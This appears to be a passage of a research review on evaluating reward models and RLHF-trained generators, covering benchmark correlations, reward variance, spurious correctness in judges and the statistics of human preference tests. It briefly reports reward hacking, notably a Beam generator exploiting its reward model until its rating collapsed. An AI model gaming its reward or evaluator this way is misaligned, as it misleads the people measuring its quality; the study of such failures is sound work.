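- **Precise instructions:** a program checks a constraint such as "answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics:** the researchers took a majority vote among answers and then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety:** the right response complies with or refuses a request according to written rules.
- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they miss the point.

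The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This resembles a calibration test because a model that scores "red" far above "green" does badly, but it doesn't compare the model's probabilities with any reviewer's choices.

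Most of the benchmark measures whether a reward model recognises correct answers, not whether it predicts reviewers. Malik and colleagues chose this because preferences are subjective. A reward model that scored confident false figures highly, as its reviewers did, would rightly lose points on the benchmark, but it might still predict those reviewers very well.

A reward model's score on the benchmark is a good predictor of how well it does best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

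Reinforcement learning gave a much weaker result. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same generator separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to train worse generators, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the generator. These had started from a different base model than the generator or had learned from different prompts. The researchers conclude that a good score is a prerequisite for reinforcement learning but "not sufficient". They advise developers to apply the top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

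### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the generator usually writes one of four budget summaries, and two reward models score them, from worst to best:

- X: 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53
- Y: 0.10, 0.50, 0.40, 0.90

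X ranks all four summaries correctly, while Y swaps the middle two. But X scores the best summary only 0.015 above its average, compared with 0.425 for Y, so each update under X pushes the generator towards that summary about 28 times less strongly. The KL penalty limits the total change. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best generator multiplies the odds of the best summary over the worst by e^(0.03/0.1), or 1.35, under X and by e^8, or nearly 3,000, under Y.

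Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the generator's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to improve the generator by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one would speed up training, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then depends on how widely a model's scores differ among texts that this generator is likely to write. Most of the model's range may be taken up by scores for gibberish that the generator never produces. GRPO partly corrects for low variance by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

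To test the theory, the researchers built a reward model that ranked every response correctly but gave them scores that were close together. The generator improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of its responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, the generator improved more with one of the imperfect models than with the true reward. With longer training, the generator's quality levelled off sooner with imperfect models and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer training runs.

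After one pass, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' text. The negative correlation is not good evidence that accuracy does harm, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

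Variance depends on the generator as well as the reward model, so no single reward model is best for every generator. When the researchers trained several generators with four public reward models, the reward model that worked best differed between generators.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Princeton group, shows that some mistakes hardly matter. If the reward model wrongly scores a text that the generator almost never writes, the error has little effect on training. Ranking two poor drafts in the wrong order also has little effect if both score below the generator's average, because training discourages both anyway.

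Some errors in the reward model even help training. Suppose the generator often writes a passable five-sentence summary and very rarely an excellent three-sentence one. If the passable summary gets its fair score of 0.8 and the excellent one gets 1, training first makes the passable summary more common because it already comes up so often, and the generator can keep writing it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the passable summary at −1, training moves directly to the excellent one.

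Shang and colleagues trained a generator on prompts with two constraints, one of which it already met much more often than the other. When it got half a point for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it got a point only for meeting both. The opposite happened with some pairs of constraints, so neither weighted nor all-or-nothing rubrics are always better.

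The researchers used this theory to build a measure that ignores errors that are probably harmless. They trained four generators with each of 13 reward models and compared the measure with the generators' true improvement, which they again scored with a reward model instead of people. The measure usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

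### Two judges with the same accuracy

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict how well a generator trained on it will perform. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter generator with each of two generative reward models: Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge. The reward was 1 when the reward model preferred the generator's response to a fixed "anchor" response from another model, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

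The difference showed up in the judges' reasons. Like Wang and colleagues, Lai and colleagues checked the reasons behind each correct verdict, in their case by comparing them with a reference explanation. They call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "spurious correctness".

| Benchmark | Right verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts, RRM-32B | Of those, wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Of those, wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
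|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

If a judge's correct verdicts rest on bullet points, the generator it trains can add bullet points to anything.

The researchers combine the two measures into a fidelity score, the share of all cases in which the judge gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, the score is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the judges they tested, the fidelity score correlated with the trained generators' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy.

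Those correlations are probably too high. They come from only a few judges, so a single collapsed run can account for much of a correlation. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the judges to do well on this measure. The reference explanations are another weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote them and checked the judges against them. It worked from reviewers' comments on HelpSteer3 but only from the correct label on the other two benchmarks. When it was itself the judge, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model. People checked 53 of its decisions and mostly agreed. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro had wrong reasons for 12.4% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 by this method and 26% in the similar test by Wang and colleagues, so the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

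Training provides better evidence. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share with wrong reasons grew from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when its reasons were also right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. A generator trained with this second version of the model averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 with the first and 53.9 before training.

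### Forecasting from six reward models

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a benchmark can forecast how well a reward model serves individual users. They had 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them but was otherwise good. Existing reward models, which did not see the user's history, chose the answer that covered the asker's points at most 76% of the time.

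The researchers then used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small generator with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy on the new benchmark and the quality of the resulting text was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The model with the lowest accuracy on the new benchmark produced the second-best text of the six in both uses.

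Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a "faithful predictor", but these numbers don't support that. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The researchers defend the rankings by noting that each reward model's accuracy rests on hundreds of pairs and has a margin of error of about three points. More pairs make each accuracy figure more precise, but the correlation is calculated across reward models, so its sample size is still six. Their PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and some ended with worse text than the generator wrote before training. The results may therefore reflect which reward models hold up best without that penalty more than which are best in ordinary use.

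None of these studies had people review the trained generators' text in its main comparisons. Malik and colleagues used standard tests, as did Lai and colleagues. The Princeton group used another reward model, and Ma and colleagues used a language model as judge. That judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were built to differ sharply, and responses from two trained generators may not differ as much. The correlations therefore show how well one automatic score predicts another. To test whether a reward model's score predicts what reviewers will think, researchers would have to train a few dozen generators and have people review each one's text.

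## Testing whether the trained text is better

Someone has to read the text produced after training to judge whether it is better. A rising reward isn't evidence of improvement, because overoptimisation can raise the score while quality falls. The reward model's benchmark accuracy isn't enough either, because it describes the reward model rather than the text.

The reviewers who supplied the training labels are weak final judges of the trained text. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a good result may show only that the generator has learned to satisfy those particular people. An automated judge fitted to their labels has the same weakness. It can compare thousands of texts cheaply, but the labels give it no information about errors that the reviewers overlooked.

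### From labels to a human check in the Beam report

The *Beam Model Technical Report* documents the whole process for one generator. Reflection, the company that built Beam, had annotators compare responses from recent versions of the model with an anchor response from another model. The annotators gave an overall preference and rated responses from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Coverage means dealing with every relevant part of the request in enough depth. Focus means avoiding tangents, filler and repetition.

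Five annotators labelled each pair, and Reflection treated the mean of the three labels that agreed most as the correct label. Every two weeks it collected fresh labels on 200–300 prompts. It used these labels to recalibrate both the generative reward model that supplied the training signal and a separate judge that tested each new version of the generator. The two models were only partly separate, since both relied on the same annotators and the same nine attributes.

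The nine ratings mostly rose and fell together. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, found one dominant "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Reflection says this matches the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score explains each choice. But the correlation could also be high because annotators who like a summary give it high marks for tone, clarity and correctness without checking each one.

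### Why coverage gave way to focus

With early, weaker versions of Beam, coverage had the largest weight in the annotators' overall preferences. As Beam improved, coverage counted for less and focus for more.

The reviewers' choices could have changed even if their standards stayed the same. Suppose a reviewer always takes off 2 points if a budget summary omits the cost and 1 point if it rambles. While half the summaries omit the cost, most of her choices depend on whether a summary includes it. Once every summary includes it, she chooses whichever one rambles less. A judge fitted only to her early choices would have learned to favor added material, and it would keep rewarding more material after the summaries included everything she needed.

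The weights can also depend on the prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with the ratings they give. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey of priorities hadn't asked about it. The association was stronger for longer prompts and controversial topics, so a judge calibrated on short, uncontroversial requests may be wrong about responses to other kinds.

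Reviewers sometimes prefer text that covers less. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a research team's entries in a shared evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. On one set of 17 topics, assessors strongly preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points. On a second set of 25 topics, there was no clear preference.

### Anchors and three training recipes

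During training, Beam's reward model compared each new response with the anchor for that prompt and rated it on a five-point scale from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The generator beat weak anchors in nearly every comparison from the start, so it could learn little from the reward. Anchors from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training. Reflection also checked anchors for false and outdated claims, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate anchor passed.

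The two responses appeared in the same order for every attempt at a given prompt, so any advantage from coming first cancelled out when GRPO compared the attempts. Scoring each response on its own worked less well because scores for the same prompt bunched together in about a quarter of the available range.

The separate judge compared each version of the generator with six other models on 455 prompts, and the results gave an Elo rating. Under the first training recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the generator exploited its reward model. Reflection switched to stronger judges and anchors for the second recipe, but the rating levelled off early. For the third, Reflection fixed the exploits it had found, and the rating rose throughout training. Reflection also penalised needless follow-up questions, a habit the generator had picked up from tasks where asking questions was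 necessary.

Someone who watched only the reward could have missed the first collapse. The judge detected it, even though the judge and the reward model were fitted to labels from the same annotators. A fitted judge is therefore useful during development.

### What the match at 56% establishes

The judge predicted that the finished Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a larger model from another developer. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

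This is good evidence that the judge's overall verdict was still close to human opinion at the end of training. If the generator had learned to exploit the judge's errors, the prediction would probably have been well above the human result. However, the report's text doesn't state how many comparisons the raters made or give a margin of error. If the raters gave one verdict for each of 300 prompts, the margin is 5.6 points either way. A perfect forecast would then come within 0.2 points of the result only about 6% of the time, so such a close match would be partly luck.

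Matching averages also don't show that the judge and the raters agreed about particular responses. Both could favour Beam 56% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated, in which case they would agree on only 51% of pairs. The real agreement was surely higher, because Reflection tuned the judge to match individual labels. Reflection reports that the judge matched them more often than annotators agreed with one another.

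Those labels, though, had already lost much of their disagreement. Suppose five annotators rate a pair from −2 (the anchor is much better) to 2 (Beam is much better), and their ratings are 1, 1, 1, −2 and −2. The mean of all five is −0.2, slightly in favour of the anchor, but the mean of the three who agree most is 1, in favour of Beam. Discarding the outliers removes careless answers, but it would also remove two readers who badly need to know the cost, which a short summary leaves out. It also makes labels look more reliable than they are, since at least three of any five votes between two responses must favour the same one.

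Taking a majority vote can also enlarge a small lead. If each annotator had a 53.4% chance of preferring Beam on every pair, a majority of a five-person panel would prefer it on about 56% of pairs. Reflection doesn't say whether it combined the final ratings this way. Publishing the win rate with all five ratings counted separately would show how much majority voting affects the result.

Beam's win over GLM-5.2 does not show how much the reviewer model contributed, because Beam and GLM-5.2 differ in size, training data and much else. By the judge's estimate, training Beam to imitate better examples had already raised its win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning started. The human check also does not establish that the preferred responses were true.

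### Designing a sound test

To find out what the reviewer model adds, researchers need a baseline trained without it. For budget summaries, they could train two copies of the same generator with similar amounts of computation, one using the reviewer model and the other using only good examples. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation study is the precedent for this test, because it compared preference training with imitation and corrected for summary length.

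The rest of the design guards against particular mistakes:

- **New prompts.** The test should use budget reports that played no part in training, labelling or tuning the judge.
- **New reviewers.** They should resemble the eventual readers and have supplied no training labels.
- **Hidden sources.** Reviewers shouldn't know which generator wrote which summary.
- **Randomised order.** Each generator's summary should come first about half the time. Unlike the attempts that GRPO compares, a person's verdicts have no built-in cancellation of the advantage of coming first.

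Experts can sometimes recognise a text's source even when it is hidden from them. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked blinded experts to guess whether each medical document came from a doctor working alone, a language model working alone, or a doctor editing a model's draft. The experts correctly identified 76% of the discharge summaries that doctors wrote alone and 60% of the edited drafts. Researchers should ask for such guesses, because an expert who recognises the source may let it affect her rating.

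Length needs a correction in the analysis. A simple one fits this equation to the reviewers' choices:

ln(odds that the trained summary wins) = a + b × difference in length

Here a is the log-odds that the trained text wins at equal length. Suppose the trained summaries win 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.405, and are 40 words longer on average. If each extra word adds 0.005 to the log-odds, length accounts for about 0.2 of the total, and the win rate at equal length is about 55%. Some of the extra words may contain facts that readers need, so researchers should report both win rates.

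### How many comparisons it takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of comparisons needed to tell a win rate from 50%:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, z₂ is 0.84. With a win rate of 56.3%:

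n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.063²) ≈ 490

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| 56.3% | 490 | 660 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

With 250 comparisons, a test would detect a true win rate of 56.3% only about half the time, so a developer who finds no significant difference in a test that size shouldn't conclude the two generators are equally good. The formula also leaves out ties. If reviewers call one pair in ten a tie, they need to see about 545 pairs to produce 490 usable choices.

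Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons, which is risky when the difference is small. A pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a result of 56% is compatible with a true win rate from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would be worth detecting.

Careful selection of prompts has limited benefit. Lee proved that when a difference is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the labels among them does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. A fixed set of structured tasks can make differences easier to detect, because verdicts vary less from one prompt to the next, but the developer then learns less about the range of requests that real users make.

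The comparisons must also be independent, and five people's judgments of the same pair aren't five independent comparisons. If any two of them agree 70% of the time and votes split about evenly, the correlation between their votes is 0.4. Five labels on each of 250 pairs are then equivalent to 1,250 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 480, independent comparisons. By this estimate, one of Reflection's fortnightly rounds could just about detect a win rate of 56.3%, provided the analysis used all five labels.

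In Takayama and colleagues' trial, seventeen doctors each wrote several documents. Editing a model's draft took 59 seconds less per discharge summary than writing from scratch. This saving was not significant when the analysis allowed for each doctor's habits (p = 0.18), but it was significant when the analysis treated every document as independent (p = 0.047).

A medical study had almost the same win rate as Beam, but its sample was too small to show a clear preference. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had 21 emergency doctors compare one-sentence patient summaries written by GPT-4o and by doctors. Of 99 cases, 11 were ties, and the doctors preferred GPT-4o's summary in 56.8% of the rest, with a 95% interval from 46.4% to 66.7%. They also rated its summaries significantly higher for accuracy, at 4.18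 out of 5 against 3.40. However, they could check both summaries only against the records available to GPT-4o, so a true detail that the original doctor had learned from the patient could have looked like a mistake.

### Preferred text and useful text

Even a perfectly designed preference test shows only which text people prefer. For a budget summary, researchers could also ask readers what the library will cost, whether the council should approve it, and how long they took to decide. Such questions can reveal problems that preference ratings miss. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people rated two chatbots about equally before they learned which one had led them to worse purchases.

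In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested the connection directly by having 126 people answer mathematics and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, people chose which of two plans they expected to help more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers measured speed and accuracy and adjusted for each person's skill.

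A majority preferred the more helpful plan for only 52.0% of mathematics questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. Six reward models were little better, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. Only about seven people tried each plan, so the measure of which plan helped more was noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have scored below 100%. But individuals also did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected, which is harder to attribute to noise in that measure.

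One question asked about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. People preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". But those who searched for the preferred phrase landed on an irrelevant page, and only 67% of the people with that plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of those with the other. People would have struggled to predict this without trying the search.

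### What expert reviewers prefer and what they miss

Several medical studies measure expert opinion alongside editing effort, errors or time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors had three minutes to improve each draft summary of a hospital stay. For each of 100 patients, they edited one draft by GPT models and one by the patient's own doctors, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the models' drafts and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior doctors who were new to the study then compared the edited versions blind and found no significant difference in overall quality.

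On those two measures, the models seem to save effort with no drawback, but the senior doctors also judged which version had fewer invented or mistaken details. The version that began as a doctor's draft did better in 52 of 200 comparisons and worse in 19, although most of the differences were slight. The editors may therefore have changed the models' drafts less partly because they missed errors. The models' drafts were also longer, which lowers the percentage changed, and the number of characters changed didn't differ significantly. Because every edit had the same time limit, the study couldn't measure time saved.

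Takayama and colleagues measured both quality and writing time. Blinded eye specialists rated edited drafts of discharge summaries 7.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for summaries that doctors wrote alone and 6.0 for unedited drafts. For referral letters, the averages were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. Only the gain for referral letters was significant after allowing for differences between doctors. Those letters took 53 seconds longer with the model's help, but this difference was not significant. Editing a draft may therefore produce better documents without saving time. Only one expert rated each case, so the trial can't show whether another would have agreed.

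Time spent reading can cancel out time saved on writing. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the model's draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time hardly changed. The way people edit also matters. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found that eye specialists spent less effort telling the model what to change than editing its drafts themselves, but the instructions introduced errors.

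Two kinds of text can also get equal ratings even when reviewers trust one more than the other. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports equal median total scores for the two kinds of summary across 292 pairs. But both blinded reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and reviewers rejected 9 of the model-written summaries.

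Serious errors are rare, so a test that counts them has to include many texts. An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9. Researchers would need about 435 texts from each of two generators to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% with 80% power.

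These medical studies show that experts can give two texts equal marks overall even when one contains more errors. The studies mostly compare a model's text with a doctor's, so they don't measure what preference training contributed.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's text improves legal decisions. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Sixty-six law students reviewed debt cases with or without a model's written recommendations, which cited the relevant passages. Students with the recommendations were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The researchers could measure accuracy because three trained assistants had already checked each case independently.

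Other legal studies are harder to combine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes one in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to other professors' answers. Another tested AI systems at finding false citations in legal briefs. One system caught 83% of the errors, the most of any tested, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Because the two studies used different tasks, a lawyer can't tell from them whether the preferred answers also contained more errors.
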